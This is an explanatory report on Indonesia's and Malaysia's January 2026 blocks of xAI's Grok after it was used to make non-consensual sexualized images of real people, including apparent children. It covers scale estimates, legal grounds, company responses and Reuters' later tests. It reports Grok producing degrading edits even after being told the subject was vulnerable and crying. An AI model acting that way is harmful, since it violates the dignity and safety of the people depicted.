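# Indonesia's and Malaysia's blocks of Grok over sexualized deepfakes, January 2026

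## What was Grok doing that led governments to act?

On 10 January 2026 Indonesia blocked Grok, an AI chatbot that also makes and alters pictures. Malaysia followed a day later. A block is a government order that cuts off a service inside a country, usually through internet providers. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) described them as the first countries to block Grok. Both governments objected to people using Grok to make non-consensual sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual or undressed images of real people who had not agreed to them. Some of those people were children. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, and Indonesia announced a conditional return on 1 February.

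Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok in 2023. Musk also controls X, the social network formerly called Twitter. xAI owns X Corp, which runs X, so governments wrote sometimes to one company and sometimes to both. X offers Grok to its users for free, and Grok also has its own website and app. In 2025 xAI added an image generator, Grok Imagine, with a "spicy mode" that produces adult content. The pictures differed between Grok on X and Grok in its own app, and so did the companies' fixes.

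### How an edit worked

X users could get Grok to alter a stranger's photograph with a one-line reply, without that person's permission. The user tagged Grok's account in a reply to the photograph and added an instruction such as "put her in a bikini". Grok then posted an altered version in the same thread, where other users, including the person pictured, could see it. In late December X also added an "edit image" button for pictures already on the platform, and many complaints followed, according to the German broadcaster DW.

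In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 percent were replies, and 97.5 percent of those replied to someone else's post. These shares cover all requests, including ordinary questions; at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. Bouchaud also tried to infer the gender of the people asking for images from profile photographs and first names, where available. Both methods gave a male share of about 83 percent, which Bouchaud presents only as a first approximation.

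On New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw from her notifications that users were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini. She assumed the software would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. When she protested there, copycats asked for more explicit ones. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), which reports her story, adds that programs that digitally undress women had existed for years, but mostly on niche websites and Telegram channels, and that they usually required some effort or money.

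Some users who posted photographs were teenagers. Bouchaud describes girls who uploaded pictures of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and other users who then replied with sexual or degrading instructions. Grok produced an image for every example Bouchaud lists.

In August 2025 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, joined other organisations in a letter warning that xAI was close to releasing a flood of non-consensual deepfakes. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) later found, after a formal investigation, that the image tool had been released without proper safeguards or enough thought about harm to privacy.

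### How many images, and of whom

All the estimates of scale come from outsiders who counted Grok's public posts on X or users' public requests to it there. The estimates exclude pictures that people made privately in the app or on the website.

Reuters' count is the narrowest and the easiest to check. Its reporters reviewed public requests made to Grok during ten minutes at midday US Eastern time on Friday 2 January, and found 102 attempts to have it put people in bikinis. Most of the targets were young women. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases, producing images of women in translucent or string-thin bikinis. It partly complied in seven more, sometimes stripping the person only to their underwear. Most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes of being posted.

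Wider counts gave much higher rates. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, followed Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, 85 percent of everything it generated. Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that the five other leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour over the same period.

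The two best-known estimates of how many sexualized images Grok posted came out on 22 January, when both blocks were already in force, so neither can have prompted them. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, used data collected by the analytics company Tweet Binder. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters used one AI model to identify images of women and another to identify sexual images among 525,000 of the posted images, all from 1 to 7 January, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized images of women, an estimate they called conservative.

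The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January, and sorted them with the help of AI. It counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. In the sample, 12,995 images met this definition, which scales up to about three million of all the images Grok posted in that period, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

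Most of the gap between 1.8 million and three million comes from different definitions. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and its criteria included any swimwear. Its two extra days explain little of the gap, since they added only about 200,000 images to the total. Neither figure strictly measures non-consensual deepfakes. Both methods classified images by what they showed, so a woman who asked Grok for a bikini picture of herself would have been counted along with Yukari. It is unclear how many women did this, though Bouchaud's figures on who replies to whom suggest that few did.

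The estimates for children are smaller and less certain. CCDH identified 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone, not counting any mistakes in judging age. Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, reported that 29 of the 101 were still publicly accessible on X on 15 January. Bouchaud's sample also had 20,000 images, from a slightly earlier period, and an AI model classified 2 percent of them as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Many of those pictures were innocent, and a manual check left 30 that showed young, sometimes very young, women or girls in minimal attire.

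The most serious finding came on 7 January, when the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, said its analysts had found sexualized and topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum. Users there boasted that they had made the images with Grok Imagine, according to The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). The IWF judged the images criminal under British law, but did not find them on X. Carroll (2026) wrote in *Illegal child abuse material generated by X's artificial intelligence Grok* that members of the public had been sending the IWF reports about Grok for days, but nothing in them had crossed the legal threshold until then. The link to Grok rests on the forum users' claims and on the analysts' judgement that the images appeared to come from it.

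It is unknown how many of the victims lived in Indonesia or Malaysia. Conger and colleagues gave no breakdown by country. Most of the posts in Bouchaud's collection were in English, followed by Spanish, Portuguese, French, Turkish and Japanese. Neither Indonesian nor Malay was on the list. When Indonesian officials announced their block, they cited initial findings about Grok's weak safeguards for photographs of Indonesian residents but gave no count of images.

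### What Musk and his companies said and changed

Musk helped popularise the feature. On 31 December he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to those posts. On 2 January he responded with laughing emojis to a series of bikini edits of famous people. Around the same time, a post on the chatbot's own account admitted to "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. X's safety team made the company's first official response on Saturday 3 January, and it announced no change to Grok.

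The company responded by warning users. Musk wrote that day that anyone who made illegal content with Grok "will suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. The safety team repeated the line, adding that X removes such content, suspends accounts permanently and works with the police. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) treats this as an attempt to shift the blame, and the criticism is fair, because the warning puts all the responsibility on the person typing, as if Grok were a neutral tool. Riana Pfefferkorn, who works on AI policy at Stanford, told Fortune that for the first time the platform itself was generating non-consensual pornography at scale. The warning also covered only illegal content, and the IWF had so far found that the reported images of children from Grok on X were not illegal. Enforcement was slow. When xAI sued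 a user over child abuse images later in 2026, The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk's xAI sues users for creating deepfake CSAM* presented it as the first time Musk had carried out his threat.

The first real restriction came at the end of that week, when Grok's account began telling people who asked for pictures that "image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers". Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January, while Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) and Nolan date it to 9 January. The dates differ because the change appears to have taken effect between Thursday and Friday, as Gold reported for CNN.

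The limit cut the number of images sharply, but Gold found that it applied only to people who tagged Grok in a post. Any X user could still use the "edit image" button, and the website and app still made pictures and video for free. The worst material also came from the website and app. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update to Bouchaud's report, records that they could produce images far more explicit than those Grok made on X, including full nudity and sexual acts.

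Even where the limit applied, critics doubted its logic, which was that a subscriber with a credit card on file is easier to trace. Henry Ajder, a British deepfake expert, said that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods, and that tracing someone afterward does not change what the model will produce. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children and a target of the images herself, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users. The British prime minister's spokesperson said that X had merely turned the making of unlawful images into a "premium service".

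On the evening of 9 January, Musk posted that his critics "want any excuse for censorship" and pointed to claims that other AI programs also made non-sexualized images of women in bikinis, according to Bernama's *Musk Claims Outcry Over Grok Deepfakes 'Excuse for Censorship'* (2026). That weekend he also called the British government "fascist." Fortune (2026) reports both remarks as replies to British ministers' threat to ban X, though people sometimes link the censorship charge to the Asian blocks.

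Musk's comparison has some merit. If other systems put women in bikinis on request, a government that singles out Grok should explain why. DiResta and Szóka (2026) offered one reason in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, writing that Grok's output was far more explicit than that of the average accessible model. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, gave another, that no earlier nudifying tool had been part of a large social network. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 and lost, with an appeal pending in January 2026. But Oh's figures, 6,700 images an hour against 79, support Ahmed's point without relying on CCDH's work.

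xAI offered no argument about the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia. When Ang (2026) asked the company to comment for *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*, it replied only "Legacy Media Lies". Other reporters got the same message.

### Timeline

The Malaysian regulator in these entries is the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC). *MCMC temporarily restricts Grok* (Yusof, 2026) is the source for who received the commission's two notices.

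- **2 January 2026:** India's IT ministry sends X a direction to remove unlawful content.
- **3 January:** The MCMC sends a notice to X Corp.
- **8 January:** The MCMC sends a notice to xAI.
- **8–9 January:** X limits image requests to Grok's account to paying users.
- **10 January:** Indonesia blocks Grok.
- **11 January:** Malaysia's "temporary restriction" takes effect.
- **14 January:** X announces further limits on edits of real people.
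- **21 January:** Malaysian officials meet representatives of X.
- **23 January:** Malaysia lifts its restriction.
- **1 February:** Indonesia announces Grok's conditional return.

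## On what legal grounds did Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok, and what did they demand?

An Indonesian regulation let a ministry block any online service that failed to keep out prohibited content. Malaysia had a criminal provision on obscene material and a new online safety law, but the safety law did not bind X. Both governments wanted X and xAI to change what Grok could produce and deal with existing pictures.

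### Indonesia: a duty on every operator

Indonesia's block started from an initial finding that Grok had no explicit and adequate settings to stop people from making and spreading pornography based on real photographs. Alexander Sabar, who heads digital space supervision at the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi), announced the finding shortly before the block. He saw a risk to privacy and to people's right to their own image, according to Legal Literacy, an Indonesian legal news site.

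Minister Meutya Hafid ordered the block on Saturday 10 January. She called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity, and classed the use of AI to make fake pornography as "digital-based violence", according to the state news agency ANTARA (2026).

She cited Regulation 5/2020 as her legal authority. This ministerial regulation covers private companies that run online services, which it calls private electronic system operators. Article 9 requires every operator to ensure that its system does not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited information, which includes pornography, according to RRI's *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content* (2026). If an operator fails to do so, the ministry may cut off access to its system. The minister can also order an operator to take down particular material and, if the operator disobeys, cut access or tell internet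 providers to do so.

The word "facilitate" matters most here because if Grok lacked safeguards, Komdigi could argue that it made pornography easy to produce and that xAI had therefore failed in its duty. The ministry did not need to show that xAI stored pornography, or to count pictures of Indonesians. RRI and ANTARA mention no takedown order that X had ignored, so Komdigi seems to have gone straight from the Article 9 duty to the block.

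The regulation is based on Indonesia's law on electronic information and transactions. Article 40(2b) of that law allows the government to cut access to electronic material with unlawful content, or to order an operator to do so. A journalist at Suara Papua, a Papuan news site the government had blocked, challenged this power together with the Alliance of Independent Journalists. They wanted officials to issue a written decision before each block. The court dismissed the petition in October 2021. According to *The Summary of the Decision of Case Number 81/PUU-XVIII/2020* (Constitutional Court of Indonesia, 2021), the majority held that unlawful material spreads faster than officials can prepare a written decision, and that anyone harmed by a block can object, appeal or go to court afterwards. Two judges, Suhartoyo and Saldi Isra, dissented. They accepted the power but wanted the government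 to give a written or digital explanation with every block, to guard against abuse.

The ruling gave Komdigi a firm legal basis for acting fast. It is a weaker precedent for blocking a tool like Grok, because the judges were considering material that already exists and breaks the law. Komdigi blocked the whole service, which also answers ordinary questions, because of what some users could make it produce, and the court's reasoning does not address a block of that kind.

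Indonesia's Regulation 5/2020 has a safe harbour for user-generated content, which protects a platform from liability for what its users post. To qualify, an operator must carry out its moderation duties, give user information to the authorities for supervision and law enforcement, and take down prohibited content. It is doubtful that Grok's pictures count as user-generated, because the user writes only a short instruction and xAI's software makes the picture. Even if they do count, the moderation duties include the Article 9 duty to keep a system from facilitating prohibited content, so the safe harbour would have been little use to xAI unless it could first show that Grok's safeguards were adequate.

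The minister objected to sexual images made without consent, but Regulation 5/2020 bans pornography whether or not the person pictured agreed. Komdigi could therefore have used the same article against consensual adult images from Grok's "spicy mode".

Komdigi summoned X to explain the harm that Grok was causing and to present concrete technical measures against future misuse. The company had to demonstrate that its safeguards worked. Meutya said that Grok's future in the country depended on X's willingness to adopt strict content filters and ethical AI standards, but she did not say how strict the filters had to be. Ashri (2026) noted in *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia*, an article for the newspaper Kompas, that Meutya also did not specify which of Grok's services the ministry was blocking or for how long.

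Article 9 covers every operator, which raises the question of why Komdigi blocked only Grok. Septiaji Eko Nugroho, who leads the Indonesian anti-hoax group Mafindo, supported the block but told Ashri that the government should extend it to other tools. He cited University of Florida research that found 19 AI apps for undressing people in photographs. Kompas also asked other chatbots for bikini edits. ChatGPT's reply warned of the risk if the subject's age was uncertain, while Google's Gemini complied with a similar request. One newspaper's trial proves little about either product, and neither had caused anything close to the volume of images on X. But a duty not to "facilitate" prohibited content is broad enough to cover many image generators, and Komdigi published no threshold for when it would act.

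### Malaysia: two notices and two replies

In response to public complaints, the Malaysian regulator, MCMC, announced an investigation on 3 January, a week before the Indonesian block, and said it would call in X's representatives. It cited Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which makes it an offence to use network services or applications to transmit obscene, indecent or grossly offensive content. MCMC said it would also investigate individual X users, Bernama reported. Section 233 applies most simply to users, since someone who posts an obscene picture has plainly transmitted it. Holding the software's maker responsible requires a further argument, which MCMC set out only after the block.

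MCMC issued notices to X Corp and xAI on 3 and 8 January. It demanded technical protections and effective moderation to prevent AI-generated content that might break Malaysian law, including Section 233. X Corp replied on 7 and 9 January. MCMC said both replies relied mainly on user reports and failed to address the risks in the tool's design and operation. Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026) describes this exchange. Communications Minister Fahmi Fadzil later called the replies inadequate and pro forma.

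If MCMC described the replies fairly, its objection was sound. A reporting system works only after Grok has made an image and someone has seen it. On X, the victim and thousands of strangers might see the image before anyone reports it. In Grok's own app, where people made the most explicit material in private, the person who requested an image might be the only one who could report it.

MCMC restricted access to Grok on 11 January, calling this a "preventive and proportionate measure" while legal and regulatory processes continued, according to Wong (2026), in *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards*. The restriction would last until X and xAI had put effective safeguards in place, particularly for women and children. Fahmi said two days later that he had ordered the restriction himself after reading MCMC's report, and that it covered only Grok, not the rest of X.

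### Which power did MCMC use?

Section 233 creates an offence but does not itself authorise blocking a website. Fahmi told Parliament on 22 January that MCMC had directed internet service providers to restrict Grok on websites and mobile platforms (The Vibes, *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups*, 2026). As the press reported them, neither his account nor MCMC's order named the legal power behind that instruction.

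MCMC most likely acted under Section 263 of the same Act, which obliges licensed companies to help the authorities prevent offences. A legal commentary, *Text of Section 263*, describes the section as the basis on which MCMC tells internet providers to block gambling, piracy and politically sensitive sites, and adds that providers who fail to comply in time risk prosecution. In July 2023, MCMC publicly reminded internet providers of their duties under the section, as Wong (2023) reported in *MCMC wants telcos to be responsible for scams and fake news*. If MCMC used Section 263 against Grok, the instruction bound the internet providers whether or not X or xAI held a Malaysian licence.

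The Online Safety Act 2025, in force since 1 January 2026, contains another blocking power, but it matches the Grok order less well. MCMC can instruct a network provider in writing to restrict harmful content outside any licensed service, which could in principle cover X. However, a user must first have reported the content to MCMC, and the provider must then make it permanently inaccessible, according to *Online safety in Malaysia* (2026), a guide by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. The Grok order was instead a temporary restriction on an entire tool.

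### Further demands and 17 complaints

X announced new limits on edits of real people on 14 January, but MCMC did not lift the block. On 16 January, MCMC issued further guidance that required comprehensive content moderation and security mechanisms. Fahmi described the test more broadly, saying X had to show that Grok could no longer produce images or video that people could misuse. Almost no image generator could pass that test if it were taken literally, since people can misuse innocent pictures too. He then gave a more workable version, saying the government would end the ban if X disabled the production of material that counted as online harm, Bernama reported.

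By 22 January MCMC had recorded 17 complaints or reports about Grok. Bernama's *Social Media Licence* (2026) lists six official complaints to MCMC, two police reports, eight social media complaints that tagged the authorities, and one first information report, the document that opens a criminal investigation. The total is tiny beside the millions of images that Grok posted worldwide. It is not a count of Malaysian victims, because people may not know that such a picture exists or may not want to report it. With so few complaints, MCMC's case rested much more on Grok's design and the companies' replies than on the number of Malaysians who had complained.

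### Why the Online Safety Act did not bind X

Malaysia's Online Safety Act seemed the obvious law to apply. Licensed services must reduce the risk that users see harmful content, protect children, provide ways to report content and get help, and prepare an online safety plan. A service that fails in these duties faces a penalty of up to 10 million ringgit (about $2.4 million at the late-2026 exchange rate). When a service receives a report of child sexual abuse material, it must immediately cut off access to the material for 24 hours while it assesses the report.

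None of this applied to X, because it had no licence. Malaysia began to require licences in January 2025 for social media and messaging services with at least eight million users in the country. Some companies did not apply, so since 1 January 2026 the government has automatically treated every service of that size as licensed. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MCMC’s announcement* describes the change as a way to capture large platforms that had not complied. The change did not cover X, which reported fewer than eight million Malaysian users.

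X supplied that figure itself, and Fortune (2025) reported that MCMC was already evaluating it when licensing began. A year later, Fahmi still told Parliament that X was exempt because of what the company had reported, and he offered no independent count in Bernama's account.

Officials nevertheless spoke as if the Act applied. On 3 January MCMC acknowledged that X had no licence but maintained that the platform was still subject to Malaysia's online safety standards, according to Free Malaysia Today's *MCMC to call up X over AI-generated obscene images* (2026). On 13 January Fahmi said the case involved potential breaches of both the Communications and Multimedia Act and the Online Safety Act. Bernama's *Obscene Content* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Our laws are sufficient." By 15 January he was saying that the Grok affair justified a review of the eight-million threshold, according to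 Free Malaysia Today's *Social media user threshold may be revised after Grok issue, says Fahmi* (2026). The two positions are hard to reconcile. The Act places these duties only on licensed services, so Fahmi's reference to it on 13 January appears to have been wrong in law, and Section 233 was the firmer legal basis.

A licence would have let MCMC threaten fines, but it would not have settled the dispute over Grok's design. The Act's detailed deadlines start when a user reports something, the same approach MCMC rejected in X Corp's replies. To demand changes to Grok itself, MCMC would have had to rely on the Act's general duty to reduce risk.

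Fahmi also called the case "hybrid", because X is a social network while Grok is an AI application. A lower licensing threshold would probably bring in X, as Rahmat Lim & Partners expected in January, but it might still miss Grok's separate website and app, since the licensing rule covers social media and messaging services. Indonesia avoided both problems because Article 9 applies to operators of any size, whether or not the service is a social network.

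In Parliament on 22 January, Fahmi repeated the promise of a review, but there is no known record of a lower threshold as of early December 2026. The figure comes from a ministerial declaration, so the government could probably change it without amending the Communications and Multimedia Act. In June MCMC consulted the public on a long list of amendments to the Act. Several concern automatic licensing, including fees and penalties for these licensees, but Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MCMC issues public consultation paper on proposed amendments* (2026) lists no change to the user threshold.

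Malaysia has also added duties for the services it already regulates. Two codes under the Online Safety Act took effect on 1 June, and a month later the ministry was still checking whether licensed platforms complied, according to The Star's *Comms ministry assessing social media platforms' compliance with Online Safety Act* (2026). The Star's *Comms Ministry* (2026) reported in August that licensed platforms must now also use official documents to verify users' ages. A separate bill on the use of AI, which might deal with tools like Grok directly, was still being drafted in November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysia Seeks Anthropic Details Before Regulator Decides on Legal Action* (2026).

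### The lawsuit that MCMC announced

Two days after the block, MCMC announced legal action against X Corp and xAI for failing to ensure the safety of users in Malaysia. It had appointed solicitors and said proceedings would begin shortly. MCMC argued that the companies could be liable even for user-generated content because "they retain control over Grok's design, deployment, moderation mechanisms, and risk-mitigation measures". This was a response to the companies' position that responsibility lay with the person who typed the request. MCMC added that the companies had not enforced their own policies, which may have made unlawful activity in Malaysia easier. The statement appears in Bernama's *MCMC To Take Legal Action Against X* (2026).

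The argument has force because, although the user chooses which stranger to undress in a picture, only the company can decide whether the software will comply. But MCMC did not explain how this control would make the companies guilty under Section 233, or say whether it planned to sue on another ground, such as negligence. A court would have had to decide whether a company "transmits" an obscene picture when its software makes one on request and posts it.

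MCMC justified the block as a precaution while legal processes continued, but there is no known record that it ever sued X Corp or xAI. Some accounts suggest otherwise. Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission announced commencement of legal action* (2026), an entry in a policy tracker, states that MCMC "initiated legal action", but it also explains that MCMC had hired lawyers and expected formal proceedings to follow. The entry's timeline ends on 23 January, when MCMC lifted the block. MCMC warned that day that it would deal firmly with any violation, but Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) mentions no lawsuit.

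MCMC sometimes carries out such threats. In 2025 it sued the messaging service Telegram and two channels on it. That November it won a default judgment against the channels, which had not responded, according to Free Malaysia Today's *MCMC presses ahead with legal action against X over user safety* (2026). On 25 November 2026 it announced two suits against Google over YouTube, seeking 600 million ringgit in all. One concerns gambling, scams and fraud, and the other republished videos of a blogger. Neither Xinhua's *Malaysia's internet regulator sues Google LLC over harmful content* (2026) nor AsiaOne's *Malaysia regulator seeks $188m damages from Google over 'harmful' content* (2026) mentions an earlier case against X or xAI.

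The Google suits also suggest why a case against X would have been harder. MCMC accuses Google of negligence and of breaching statutory duties and licence conditions, but X had no licence conditions to breach. MCMC also bases its claim partly on the staff time it spent on more than 50,000 items of harmful content, whereas it had recorded only 17 complaints about Grok. It has not said whether either difficulty affected its decision.

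In its June consultation, MCMC proposed giving people harmed by a breach of the Communications and Multimedia Act the right to bring civil proceedings, even if prosecutors have not charged anyone.

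## Did the blocks work, and why were they lifted?

The blocks were not very effective at keeping people away from Grok. Reporters were still using it in Indonesia two days after the order, and it still answered accounts in Malaysia. The governments had more success getting X to deal with them. X tightened Grok's image editing worldwide on 14 January, while both blocks were in force, then sent representatives to Malaysia and a letter to Indonesia. But Europe and the United States were also pressing the company at the time. After the changes, Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualized pictures of people who had not consented.

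### Why Grok stayed within reach

An internet provider can block a website by refusing to connect customers to its address, and an app by blocking the servers it depends on. But Grok also runs inside X, where its replies travel over the same encrypted connection as posts, so the provider can tell that a customer is using X but not whether they are reading a post or asking Grok for a picture. To stop people from using Grok there, Indonesia or Malaysia would have had to block all of X or persuade X to switch Grok off in the country.

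Both governments left X open. Blocking it in Indonesia would have been drastic, because X had 25.2 million accounts there in early 2025, according to Datareportal figures that Ashri cites. That made Indonesia X's third-largest country by number of accounts.

At 7 a.m. on Monday 12 January, Kompas found that Grok answered questions both on its own website and on X. Only paying X subscribers could freely make or edit pictures, apparently because of a limit X had set the week before, not because of the block. Ashri suggested that the block was incomplete because it was only days old and people were using workarounds. Workarounds existed, but they would explain Kompas's result only if its reporters were using one.

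Many X users meanwhile complained that their direct messages had stopped working, and some had trouble posting replies. Ashri does not establish that the block caused these faults. If it did, Komdigi's block disrupted ordinary conversation on X while Grok was still running.

The Guardian found that Grok still answered accounts in Malaysia too. By 19 January there were reports that the Indonesian block affected only the app and left the website open. Chisom noted in *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* that neither government had addressed the gaps.

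It is harder to tell how much people kept using Grok despite the blocks. Neither Komdigi nor MCMC is known to have published figures on its use before and after, and use may have fallen sharply among casual users even though a few journalists got through. Such a fall would have done some good, because people made the most explicit pictures on the website and app. Still, even a perfect block would have restrained only people inside the country. Someone in Brazil or Britain could still alter a photograph of an Indonesian woman, and her friends in Jakarta could see the result on X.

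### What X changed on 14 January

X's safety team announced late on Wednesday 14 January that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for all users including subscribers. Making or editing any picture through that account remained limited to paying users, a restriction X now called an "extra layer of protection", according to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

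The team also announced a geoblock, which would disable a function based on the user's location. It would stop users from generating pictures of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" through Grok's account or the version of Grok built into X "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the statement quoted by DW. Some reports treated the geoblock and the limit on editing as one measure. Star Tribune's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the whole change as applying only where such pictures were illegal. According to the wording DW quotes, the limit on editing through Grok's account applied worldwide and only the geoblock depended on local law.

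X did not list the countries, which left the company to decide whether a bikini picture of an adult counted as pornography under Indonesia's Regulation 5/2020 or as obscene or indecent under Malaysia's Section 233. An Indonesian user could only find out which rules X was applying by trying to generate such a picture.

### How much did the blocks have to do with it?

The limit to paying subscribers came before either block, so the blocks cannot have caused it. The changes of 14 January came four days after Indonesia's order and three after Malaysia's, so the blocks may have prompted them, but the company had plenty of other reasons to act that week.

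On Monday 5 January, the European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters of Grok's output, "This is not spicy. This is illegal." Fortune (2026) reported his remarks along with a call in Poland for new legislation. British ministers were threatening to ban X, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation just as the blocks began, as Ng and Tarigan reported. French authorities said they would investigate. Several US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, which would have hurt the company in every country at once. On the day of X's announcement, California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI.

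X did not say which of these had prompted the change. The blocks were the harshest measures any government had yet taken, and they showed that governments could carry out a threat to cut off Grok. But the sequence of events would look much the same if X had been responding only to Britain, Brussels and California. The blocks probably added to the pressure, but there is no good evidence that X would have kept the old settings without them.

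The evidence that the blocks had an influence is stronger for X's dealings with the two governments. Before the Malaysian block, X Corp had sent MCMC two written replies that relied mainly on user reports. Ten days after it, X's regional representatives were in the minister's building in Putrajaya. Malaysia also kept its restriction for nine days after the worldwide changes, so a public announcement had not been enough for MCMC. X may have been readier to meet once it had new safeguards to show, but it seems unlikely that it would have supplied documents to MCMC or written to Indonesia's minister if Grok had been freely available in both countries.

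### Malaysia: a meeting, some documents and a quick return

Fahmi, his deputy Teo Nie Ching and senior MCMC officials met X's Asia-Pacific representatives for an hour on 21 January. The representatives said that X had tightened its controls on image editing and video generation, and that people could no longer misuse Grok to make or edit harmful content involving pornography, sexual material or incest. Fahmi later told Bernama as fact that nobody could now use Grok to turn pictures or videos into obscene ones. Free Malaysia Today's *Grok can no longer generate explicit content, says Fahmi* attributes the confirmation to X.

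X also submitted documents to MCMC. On 23 January Fahmi said MCMC had reviewed them and verified that "several measures to enhance the safety of the application" were working. According to Malay Mail, he added that the problems the public had complained about were no longer occurring. MCMC lifted the restriction the same day, twelve days after imposing it.

MCMC described its grounds more modestly. It said X had "confirmed that the required security measures have been implemented", and that the commission had taken into account the company's explanations and "initial confirmation", Bernama reported. That is compatible with Fahmi's account, but it does not establish that MCMC's staff tried to make Grok produce a forbidden picture and failed. They may only have read X's documents and found them convincing. MCMC also did not specify the measures, as The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume,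 lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) pointed out.

This standard was looser than the near-impossible one Fahmi had set a week earlier. At the press conference he praised X's willingness to meet, exchange views and commit to Malaysian law. MCMC kept the right to monitor Grok and warned that it would act on any violation, though it no longer mentioned the legal action it had announced.

### Indonesia: a letter and a promise to test

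Indonesia held out for nine days longer. On Sunday 1 February Komdigi announced that it was restoring access conditionally, after X Corp had written to Meutya. ANTARA lists four kinds of measure from the letter:

- stronger technical safeguards
- limits on access to certain features
- tighter internal policies and enforcement
- procedures for responding to incidents

Almost any large platform could claim to have something in each of these categories. The second might have meant the limit to paying subscribers, a ban on bikini edits or the removal of "spicy mode", but Komdigi did not specify which. Polri's *Ministry Normalizes Grok AI Access Following X Corp’s Compliance Commitment* (2026), from the Indonesian police's news site, reports that Alexander Sabar referred to "high-risk features", which is only slightly more specific.

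It is unclear how much X had already done. Reporting on the same announcement, ANTARA quotes Sabar as describing "concrete plans to improve its services", while RRI's *Indonesia's Government Closely Monitors Grok on Social Media* (2026) reports that X Corp claimed to have already implemented the measures. The difference matters because a plan is weaker evidence than a working filter, and Komdigi had originally called X in to present concrete measures.

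Sabar said Komdigi would continuously verify and test every step X claimed to have taken, and would block Grok again if it found inconsistencies or further violations. He called X's written commitment "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision." Fahmi said MCMC had verified X's measures before Malaysia restored Grok, whereas Komdigi restored access based on X's commitment and promised to test the measures later. Komdigi's approach gave X a continuing reason to comply, but only if the ministry ran the tests and was prepared to act on a bad result.

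The date users regained access is slightly uncertain. Sabar was already talking about the restoration on Saturday 31 January, according to MARKETECH APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026). In a statement the next day, the ministry referred to "processing" the resumption, so some providers may have reconnected Grok even later. Many users may not have noticed the restoration because the block had been so patchy.

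X Corp's letter to Meutya and the documents it gave MCMC are not known to be public. Neither regulator has published test results, a list of prompts or a pass mark. Some secrecy is defensible, since a detailed account of a filter can help people get past it. But the regulators could have published how many requests they tried and how many Grok refused, which would not have revealed how the filter works.

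### What Reuters found when it tried Grok

Reuters did publish such numbers. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. For each request, they invented a story in which the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carries their account.

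| Dates of requests | Requests | Sexualized images produced | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first batch, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. One reporter in London asked for a picture of a shy male colleague in a bikini to share at the office as a joke, then added that the man had been abused as a child. Grok produced more pictures, and kept producing them after the reporter wrote that the colleague had seen them and was crying.

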